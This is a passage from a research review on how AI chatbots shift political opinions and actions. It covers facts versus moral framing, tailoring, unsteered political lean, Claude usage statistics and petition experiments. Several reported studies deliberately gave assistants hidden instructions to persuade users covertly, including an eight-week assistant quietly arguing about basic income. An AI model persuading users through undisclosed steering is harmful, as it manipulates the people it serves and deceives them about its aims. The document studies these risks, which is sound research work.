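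In these conversations, people who initially disagreed with the chatbot's position moved 15.2 points on average, compared with 9.4 for all participants. With the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the figures were 26.1 and 15.9. As in the election experiments, opponents had more room to move, and disagreeing with the chatbot's position does not mean that they held different values.

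### When asking for more facts backfires on the chatbot

Chen and colleagues gave newer models the same word-for-word instruction to use facts in their experiments on immigration and the minimum wage, and found no advantage overall. The table shows, in percentage points, how many more people took the chatbot's side than in the placebo group.

| Model and date of experiment | Plain instruction | Instruction to use facts |
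|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, August 2025 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, August 2025 | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1, August 2025 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4, August 2025 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, November 2025 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3, November 2025 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5, November 2025 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4, November 2025 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the instruction helps Claude and Grok but harms GPT. The harm to GPT is large and appeared in both experiments. The gains for Claude and Grok are less certain because in August they were under one point and could easily be due to chance.

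These figures count only whether people ended up on the chatbot's side, so they miss smaller changes of opinion. Facts look more persuasive in the August results when opinions are measured on the full five-point scale. The instruction raised Gemini's effect from 0.48 to 0.60 points and Claude's from 0.56 to 0.65, but lowered GPT-4.1's from 0.59 to 0.50.

To find out why the results differed, the researchers had a language model rate 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on each of ten strategies. With the plain instruction, GPT-5 was unusually likely to urge people to act, such as by signing a petition or calling their state representative. Each additional point in the rating for these calls to action was associated with 0.38 points more opinion change on the five-point scale, compared with 0.007 points for the use of sources and numbers, which is indistinguishable from zero.

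That does not show that calls to action persuade people. A chatbot may suggest a petition because the user has already changed their mind, and keep rebutting a user who has not. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem. It also applies to evidence, because a chatbot may cite more figures when someone resists.

Lin and colleagues instead forbade some chatbots in their election experiments to use facts, and those chatbots were less persuasive. Chen and colleagues object that such a ban may make a chatbot worse in other ways, such as by leaving it unable to answer a direct question. Even if the ban is a fair test, the two findings are compatible. A chatbot with no facts may have little to say, while one that already uses some may gain nothing from adding more, especially if they replace something that was already persuasive.

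### Moral language

Psychologists surveyed thousands of people around the world about what they considered morally relevant and proposed five "moral foundations": care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In the United States, liberals tend to put more weight on care and fairness than conservatives do, while conservatives tend to put more on loyalty, authority and purity. In these terms, moral reframing means arguing for a position by appealing to the foundations its opponents favour.

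Suppose a larger defence budget would raise soldiers' pay by 5 per cent. A chatbot could make the same argument in two value frames:

- **Loyalty:** Soldiers stand by their country, and their country should stand by them. A larger budget would raise their pay by 5 per cent.
- **Fairness:** People who do dangerous work deserve a fair wage. A larger budget would raise soldiers' pay by 5 per cent.

The side and the fact are the same in both versions. If moral reframing works, the fairness version should do better with liberals who oppose higher spending, because they can accept it without giving up a value they hold. But reframing usually also changes which facts are presented. A longer fairness version might include the point that the army pays everyone of the same rank equally, whatever their background, and a reader who hadn't known that might respond to the information alone.

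People rarely reframe arguments to fit their opponents' values without help. In an early American experiment, 93 liberals wrote a case for same-sex marriage to convince conservatives, with a chance of a $50 bonus if it worked. About 74 per cent appealed to liberal values and only 9 per cent to conservative ones. Follow-up experiments, including one on military spending, found that reframed arguments usually persuaded opponents more, apparently because they made the position seem closer to opponents' own values. *Morally reframed arguments can affect support for political candidates* (Voelkel and Feinberg, 2018) extended the technique to the 2016 presidential election and reported that it could weaken people's support for their own party's candidate.

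Moral framing has looked less promising in later research on the environment. *Red, white, and blue enough to be green* (Wolsko and colleagues, 2016) reported that appeals to conservative values narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives. *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism* (Voit, Twardawski and Fischer, 2026) describes two studies that tried to replicate this, in which the appeals did not bridge the gap in attitudes or intentions.

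One possible reason is that researchers had guessed people's values from their politics. *Red, blue, and morally alike* (Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on climate change that measured the values of 3,455 people directly. Most liberals and most conservatives had the same top value, care and compassion. Messages that appealed to a person's actual top value modestly increased concern about the climate and support for climate policies, whatever the person's politics. The researchers report that messages based on a wrong guess backfired among moderates and conservatives. An appeal to purity aimed at conservatives in general would therefore not match most conservatives' top value.

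A chatbot should have an advantage here, because it can ask people what they value before it argues. Direct tests of chatbots that do this seem to be rare. Both defence-spending chatbots discussed earlier were told to appeal to thrift, so that experiment cannot show how much the appeal added to their persuasiveness.

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest test of moral framing. They instructed some chatbots to first explore the user's values, listening for words that suggested fairness, care or loyalty, and then show how the position served those values. Across the three experiments, these chatbots persuaded people 0.78 points less than chatbots with the plain instruction. People who talked to them still moved about 7.6 points more than the control group.

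However, the test did not isolate the effect of moral language, because the moral chatbots also made just over one claim fewer per conversation than the plain ones. At 0.30 points per claim, that would explain a little under half of the 0.78-point gap. The opening questions may explain some of the rest. Participants could leave after two turns, and those who did might have said what they valued without hearing much of an argument. Consistent with this, the chatbots that listened at length before arguing did even worse, at 1.5 points below the plain instruction.

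The comparison also averages over everyone, including people who already supported the position. Reframing is meant to persuade opponents, so a gain among them could be missed in the average.

Chen and colleagues' experiments compare facts with moral framing indirectly. Their chatbots made more moral appeals with the plain instruction and gave more evidence when instructed to use facts. They were about equally persuasive overall with either instruction, so replacing some moral language with evidence made little difference on average. But the models produced their moral appeals without being instructed to match them to the user's values.

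Moral argument can also persuade people without new facts. Lyu and colleagues' chatbots shifted people's judgements of dilemmas that already stated the relevant facts, and in other experiments people accepted ChatGPT's moral advice just as readily when it gave no reasons. New facts therefore cannot be the main reason chatbots persuade people about moral dilemmas, although they may be for policies that most people know little about.

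### Fit to the person

A chatbot can also tailor its arguments to things about a person other than their moral values. It might stress fuel prices to a commuter and hospital waiting times to a pensioner. This differs from appearing to share the user's party, which changes how the chatbot presents itself rather than what it argues.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of tailoring arguments. In the first experiment, they added the participant's initial rating and written reasons to the chatbot's instructions. In the second experiment, they trained models on conversations that also included details such as age, gender, education, ideology and party. In the second and third experiments, they gave the same information to the model that chose between draft replies. Across all three methods, tailoring added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.22 to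 0.64. No single method added more than one point.

Tailoring can help only if different people respond best to different arguments. Suppose an argument from thrift moves thrifty people 10 points and everyone else 9, while an argument from security moves thrifty people 9 and everyone else 10. A chatbot that picks an argument at random moves people 9.5 points on average. One that always picks the right argument moves them 10, so even perfect tailoring adds only half a point. Hackenburg and colleagues take their small result as evidence that people's responses to the same argument differ less than many theories assume.

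Some researchers warn that personalised persuasion is powerful, while others find little or no effect. Study size may explain part of this disagreement. Judging by the margins of error in the British experiments, opinions varied by about 16 points after adjustment for people's first answers. With that much variation, a study would need more than 20,000 people in each group to reliably detect a gain of 0.43 points. A study with a few hundred people would usually miss such a gain or greatly exaggerate it.

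The studies may also disagree because they compare different things. Someone writing a fixed message knows nothing about the reader, so a personal profile can add a lot. In a conversation, people reveal much of what a profile would contain. In an example that Chen and colleagues reproduce, a participant opposed lower tuition for immigrants who are in the country illegally. When the chatbot asked why, the participant mentioned cost and the number of college places, so the chatbot could answer both points without a profile. Studies should therefore find a smaller gain from giving a chatbot a profile than from using one to tailor a fixed message.

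Personal details are also a poor substitute for values. Hackenburg and colleagues' chatbots were given people's ideology and stated reasons, but no direct measure of their moral values. If most conservatives put care first, as Reinero and colleagues found, a chatbot that infers from someone's party that they put loyalty or purity first will often choose the wrong argument. The small gain from tailoring to personal details therefore doesn't rule out a larger gain from tailoring to measured values, although the gain Reinero and colleagues found was modest.

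### Separating facts from moral language

Facts can overcome a disagreement to the extent that it depends on something people did not know. The British results suggest that it often does, at least for policies people have not thought much about. But someone who knows the figures and still puts schools before security has no reason to change that order when given more figures. With moral language, a chatbot can at most show this person that defence spending also serves something they value, such as fair pay. If it serves nothing they value, neither approach is likely to persuade them, and the chatbot would have to change the values themselves. None of these policy experiments tested whether a chatbot can do that.

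Separating the two explanations requires an experiment that varies them independently. Researchers could recruit opponents of higher defence spending and measure their values a week beforehand. Four chatbots would then argue for higher spending:

| | Value the person ranks high | Value the person ranks low |
|---|---|---|
| **Many facts** | Ten facts from a fixed list | The same ten facts |
| **Few facts** | Two facts from the list | The same two facts |

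If people respond mainly to facts, the top row should be more persuasive than the bottom row by about the same amount in both columns. If moral language matters more, the left column should be more persuasive than the right, whatever the number of facts. Facts might also persuade only when they come with a value the person holds, in which case the top left cell would be more persuasive than the other three. A control group would show whether the unwelcome value pushes people away from the chatbot's position or only weakens persuasion. All four chatbots should begin arguing at the same turn, so that none has less time to argue because it asks questions first.

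If opinions vary as much as they did in the British experiments, detecting a one-point difference between the columns would take about 8,000 people across the four cells. Detecting whether facts work one point better with a welcome value would take about 32,000. Both samples are feasible, since Hackenburg and colleagues recruited more than twice the larger number. Keeping the chatbots to the list would be harder, because people ask questions, and a chatbot that refuses to answer may fail to persuade them for that reason alone.

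## How much of this happens in ordinary use, and does it reach behaviour?

Chatbots probably shift few value-laden decisions in ordinary use, because most of them don't argue for a side and most conversations don't involve such decisions. When a chatbot does argue for a side, it can change what people do as well as what they think. In two British experiments, conversations with AI models led many more people to sign real petitions, although the researchers paid participants to take part.

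### Chatbots without instructions to persuade

To test whether an unsteered chatbot's political lean influences its users, researchers need to know which way it leans on the topic discussed. Aldahoul and colleagues therefore first measured the leanings of 43 models. They asked the models to vote on 1,221 bills as if they were members of Congress, rule on 1,749 cases as if they were Supreme Court justices, and answer 46 policy questions as if they were voters. This let them place the models on the same scales as 1,327 real legislators, 16 justices and 60,000 survey respondents.

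The models looked moderate compared with legislators but liberal compared with voters, among whom all of them fell on the Democratic side. A model's overall position also poorly predicted its position on any one issue. Mistral Large, for example, gave liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones on policing. The persuasion experiment therefore used liberal-leaning and conservative-leaning models chosen separately for each topic.

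In one study, 1,523 Americans recruited on Prolific each considered four proposals, one each on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each proposal, a computer assigned the person to one of six conditions. In four of them, the person talked with a model that leaned liberal or conservative on the topic and was either steered to argue that side or left to behave naturally. In the other two, the person either talked with a chatbot that presented both sides or had no conversation. Participants then said whether they supported or opposed the proposal.

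The odds ratios in the table compare the odds of a conservative answer after talking to a conservative-leaning model with the odds after talking to a liberal-leaning one. A ratio of 1 means the model's leaning made no difference.

| Comparison | Odds ratio | 95 per cent interval | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered and unsteered chatbots together | 1.48 | 1.28 to 1.72 | +3.5 |
| Unsteered chatbots alone | 0.98 | 0.82 to 1.17 | −0.2 |
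| Steered chatbots relative to unsteered ones | 3.36 | 2.46 to 4.61 | +10.6 |

The overall shift of 3.5 points averages a large effect from steered chatbots with one close to zero from unsteered chatbots, so it depends on how many conversations the researchers chose to steer. They assigned more people to the unsteered chatbots because a small effect there would be hard to detect, and this lowered the average.

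Aldahoul and colleagues preregistered an odds ratio of 1.56 as the smallest meaningful effect. The interval for unsteered chatbots ends well below that, at 1.17. If odds ratios convert to percentage points at the same rate as in the top row, these figures correspond to about 4 points and 1.4 points. The experiment therefore rules out a 4-point shift from a three-minute conversation, but not a 1-point shift. A 1-point shift would still be slightly larger than the effect of the average advertisement in the 2020 presidential race, which moved vote choice by 0.8 points according to research that Aldahoul and colleagues cite.

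Unsteered chatbots may have had little effect because their replies seldom show a political lean. The researchers also took users' opening questions from about a thousand real political conversations with ChatGPT and put them to five other models. Three further models judged these replies and ChatGPT's originals. Liberal replies outnumbered conservative ones for every model, but the judges classed between 64 and 81 per cent of each model's replies as neutral. A model that picks the liberal option when it has to answer "support" or "oppose" may still give a balanced account when someone asks it to explain gun laws.

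The study's least secure finding is that people moved less when a model argued against their own party. The difference was about 6 percentage points and remained significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.037), but only when the researchers combined steered and unsteered conversations. They had predicted no difference, and their pilot study had suggested the opposite. The pattern was nearly as strong in the unsteered conversations, where there was no average shift. Either people there moved towards models on their own side and away from the others, or existing differences between the parties affected the estimate. Aldahoul and colleagues say the result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

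### An assistant that argued quietly for eight weeks

A company could also secretly steer a popular chatbot. To test what might happen, Velez and colleagues built an AI assistant with web search, voice and image features, and had registered voters use it from the summer of 2026. For the first four weeks, they paid participants for weekly tasks, such as planning a trip, to get them used to the assistant. Participants could also bring over a summary of their preferences from the AI they normally used.

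The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 people had a version of the chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income. The other 1,738 had the ordinary version, and at the end 632 of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy. Everyone earned $4 for each week they held at least ten conversations, on any subject.

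In hidden instructions, Velez and colleagues told the assistant to raise basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally. They chose this policy because it should have been a favourable case for persuasion. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians of both parties have endorsed similar ideas, and it relates to everyday subjects such as jobs and money. AI companies also have a plausible motive to promote it, as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

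| | Eight weeks of quiet persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on attitudes | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| 95 per cent interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Movement on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical number of words about basic income, per conversation | 54 | 212 |

The quiet version had about a tenth of the effect of the open conversation. Its effect was barely significant on the preregistered one-sided test (p = 0.025), and the confidence interval reaches zero. The interval for the change in support for the monthly payment runs from −1.6 to +3.7 points.

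Nearly everyone who faced a persuasive chatbot in this study heard arguments against their own view, so the results are also relevant to cases where a person's values differ from the chatbot's. The open conversation moved supporters of basic income 0.42 SD towards opposing it, and opponents 0.22 SD towards supporting it. With the quiet version, opponents moved further than supporters (0.057 SD compared with 0.022), probably because arguments for the policy were easier to slip in than arguments against it. Neither group moved away from the chatbot's side on average. The quiet version's effect did not depend on how strongly people had felt at the start. These comparisons were unplanned.

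In an earlier test on Prolific, a single conversation about basic income moved people by 0.56 SD with one of the two models that powered the assistant and by 0.82 SD with the other. Both effects are well above the 0.36 SD among registered voters. Paid survey-takers may be easier to persuade than voters in general, but differences between the two experiments could also explain the gap.

### Where the quiet persuasion was lost

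A message persuades people only if they both receive it and accept it. Most survey experiments measure only acceptance, because they pay people to receive the message. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) accounts for both steps in comparing the cost of persuading voters by chatbot with that of ordinary campaigning.

Velez and colleagues had expected almost everyone with the altered assistant to come across basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. The researchers then added an economics story to the assistant's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page, for all three groups. By the end, 60 per cent had come across at least one mention of the policy, but only 44 per cent had had a conversation in which the assistant clearly argued its assigned side.

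The mentions were also unevenly spread. People with the altered assistant held about 65 conversations each, and 3.4 per cent of these mentioned basic income, or 2.2 per person. If the mentions had been spread randomly, only about 11 per cent of people would have seen none (e^−2.2 = 0.11). The actual figure was nearly four times as high, so the assistant had repeated openings to mention basic income with some people and none with others.

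Among people who answered the final survey, having the altered assistant raised the share who heard at least one argument for its side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the 0.034 SD effect by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 SD on the people it reached. Missed exposure therefore halved the effect, but even among people who heard an argument, the effect was only about a fifth of the 0.36 SD found in the open conversation. The assistant rarely had an opening to persuade people, and its arguments were weak when it did.

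One reason is that they are short. People who heard any argument heard one in an average of 2.7 conversations. At 54 words each, that is about 150 words in eight weeks. The open conversation devoted 212 words to the policy in one sitting, and participants had to respond to them.

Timing matters too, because people gave their opinions minutes after the open conversation but often weeks after a quiet mention. When a conversation had offered an opening for the argument in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect on people who heard it was 0.14 SD, twice the overall figure. This group was not chosen at random, so the comparison is only suggestive. The researchers dropped their planned later survey, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 SD effect would have lasted.

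Such effects can fade quickly, as a side experiment on the same platform shows. Before the main study, the researchers randomly gave 4,423 participants an assistant that either argued that social media is good for mental health or gave a balanced account, and paid them to discuss the subject. The one-sided assistant shifted opinions by 0.17 SD during the test, and the effect was 0.10 SD three weeks later. After about nine weeks, it was 0.03 SD and no longer detectable. The experiment also shows that an assistant with hidden instructions can persuade people on this platform when they discuss the subject those instructions cover.

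Velez and colleagues doubt that more exposure would have moved people further. They used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings each person would offer. The third with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but did not move detectably further. This is weak evidence. If the effect grew in proportion to the number of conversations, it would have been about 0.05 SD in the third with the most openings and 0.02 SD in the third with the fewest, and the experiment was too small to detect that difference.

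A company that argued harder would also risk annoying its customers. Even the restrained version made people slightly more likely to say that the assistant seemed biased (by 0.12 SD) and was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (by 0.11 SD each). They did not send detectably fewer messages, but they were being paid to talk to it, so we can't tell from the study whether ordinary customers would have left.

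The researchers point out that their study could overstate or understate the effect of quiet persuasion. The effect would probably have been even smaller on a polarised issue, or without payments and suggested economic topics. A determined company could have a larger effect by training its model to be persuasive, steering it towards biased sources or giving it bolder instructions. The warning on the consent form may also have put participants on guard, and they had used the assistant for only a month before it began trying to persuade them.

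### How often people bring up politics

Steering a chatbot could influence politics most when people bring up politics themselves. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in September. The company's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) repeated the analysis for Election Day. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* used data that Anthropic had released for April and May.

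| Period in 2026 | Kind of conversation | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| April and May (Free Systems) | Mainly about politics and public records | About 0.5% |
| September (Anthropic) | Touching on politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| September (Anthropic) | About elections or voting | 0.51% |
| September (Anthropic) | Asking whom or what to vote for | About 0.01% |
| Election Day (Anthropic) | Touching on politics | About 10% |
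| Election Day (Anthropic) | About elections or voting | More than 5% |

The tenfold gap between the spring and September figures comes largely from different definitions. Free Systems counted only conversations whose main topic was politics or public records. By that definition, politics was about as common a topic as home furnishing. Anthropic's broader count included people following the news, researching public policy for work or finding their way around government services.

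Requests for advice are rarer still. Free Systems found that 3 per cent of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation, or about 0.015 per cent of all conversations (0.03 × 0.5 per cent). This is close to Anthropic's figure of 0.01 per cent for requests about how to vote, although Free Systems' figure may include advice on other matters. Anthropic's figure is a rough estimate because it represents only about 25 of the 250,000 conversations.

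Political use rises quickly around elections. Free Systems compared eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that voted later, and estimated that a primary raised the share of political conversations by about a fifth. Between September and Election Day, the share of conversations about elections or voting rose roughly tenfold. The rise in 2024 was smaller. According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024*, election-related activity went from under 0.5 per cent of all use of Anthropic's products to just over 1 per cent near the vote. The 2024 figures include companies' use of Claude in their own software, so they are not directly comparable with those for 2026.

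Most people who raise politics with a chatbot want information. Anthropic reports that in the week of the 2024 election, about two-thirds of election conversations asked Claude to explain or analyse something. In 2026, too, most people asked how to register or where candidates stood. But Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help weighing their options or deciding how to vote when asking about judicial races and ballot measures. Many voters know little about the choices in these contests, and the experiments on obscure policies suggest that a chatbot's description influences people most when they have little other information.

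The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who consulted Claude about the primary for mayor of Los Angeles. She wanted to keep a Republican, Spencer Pratt, out of the top two places. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a city council member. The advice served a goal she already had, so she could follow it without changing her values. But it could have decided her vote between two candidates she might have supported, and with a slightly different judgement about tactics, Claude would have recommended Raman.

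A small share of conversations can also involve many people. If every conversation had a 5.75 per cent chance of touching on politics, someone who had ten a week would have about a 45 per cent chance of at least one political conversation that week. But political conversations probably cluster among the same users, as the mentions of basic income did. Velez and colleagues expect those users to be the most politically engaged, whose opinions are usually the hardest to change. The voters who ask about an unfamiliar judge the night before an election seem less likely to fit that description.

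All these figures describe Claude, whose American users most often want help with business, homework or promotional writing. Users of other chatbots may talk about politics more or less often. Free Systems notes that a recent Google report on the use of its Gemini chatbot did not count political uses separately, and that pollsters rarely ask about them. On the assistant built by Velez and colleagues, 0.7 per cent of conversations in August and September concerned the midterms, close to Anthropic's figure for September. But the participants were voters with an above-average interest in politics, and the researchers were paying them to talk to it.

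### Signatures and money

Hackenburg and colleagues measured action as well as opinion in two petition experiments with 14,779 British adults, in September 2025 and March 2026. Participants talked for about seven minutes to an AI model that had been told to persuade them to sign a real petition without revealing that aim. The causes included nuclear disarmament, electoral reform and the treatment of pigs. A control group instead talked to a model about a neutral topic, such as recycling.

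Anyone willing to sign then went to a separate page, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the organisation and submitted the form. People could stop at any point, and the researchers counted only those who finished. The table shows how the persuasive conversations changed behaviour compared with the control group.

| Outcome | First experiment | Second experiment |
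|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Directed charity money to the petition's sponsor instead of an alternative | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |
| Donated from their own bonus | +£0.08 | |
| Clicks in a dull task that raised money for the sponsor | +2.3 | |

The effects are smaller when the action takes more money or effort. Signing a petition took a minute, and choosing between charities cost participants nothing. When participants gave from their own bonus, they gave 8 pence more, or about 5 per cent of the bonus. Extra clicks raised about 7 pence per person, at 3 pence a click, and that result was no longer significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty. In the lottery experiment by Maier and colleagues, where the chatbot had no cause to promote, its advice did not detectably change how much people gave to charity.

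The rise in signatures was still large compared with the change in opinion. In the second experiment, support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 SD, while signing rose by 19.7 percentage points, which is at least 0.39 SD. Many people may have already agreed with the cause and needed only a prompt to sign. That would fit the finding that the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters, who were acting on values they already held.

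Part of the effect may also come from learning about the petition and being asked to sign it. The control group discussed something else, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of a persuasive conversation from that of a plain description of the petition followed by a polite request. A canvasser can provide both without a long argument. Hackenburg and colleagues compared their effects with those in other petition experiments and found them similar to, and often larger than, the effects of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages, though the comparison is loose because the studies varied a great deal.

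Facts seem to do less for action than for opinion. In the first experiment, telling the models to give information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for models with a randomly chosen persuasion strategy. But the two kinds of instruction brought in about the same number of signatures. In the second experiment, the researchers tested eight strategies, and giving information about the issue produced the fewest extra signatures:

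| Strategy | Extra signatures, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Combine any of the other strategies | 23.7 |
| Plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Build up from small commitments to a pledge | 20.6 |
| Give facts about the issue | 16.2 |

The other four strategies, which included stirring up emotion and asking people to imagine regretting doing nothing, fell between the top and bottom rows. All eight worked, and the choice between them mattered less than whether the conversation took place. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle may be getting people to engage with a persuasive chatbot at all, which fits what Velez and colleagues saw with their quiet assistant.

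The apparent lack of a link between effects on opinions and effects on signatures comes from comparing whole conditions. The correlation was 0.05 across the fifteen conditions of the first experiment (95 per cent interval about −0.5 to 0.55) and 0.18 across the eight strategies of the second (about −0.6 to 0.8), so the true correlations could be much higher.

There is better evidence that changes in opinion and signatures have different causes. Across conditions in both experiments, how much people said they had learned correlated strongly with the effect on opinion (0.87 and 0.85) but not with the effect on signatures (−0.15 and −0.16). These correlations compare conditions, so they don't show whether a person who changed their mind was more likely to sign. For example, a strategy could persuade few people and gain few signatures even if everyone it persuaded signed.

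None of these experiments measured how anyone voted. Lin and colleagues asked people which candidate they would choose, and Velez and colleagues treated support for the monthly payment as a vote in an imaginary referendum. Signing a petition right after a conversation is a weak guide to voting, because voters usually have days or weeks to forget the chatbot's arguments and hear from the other side.
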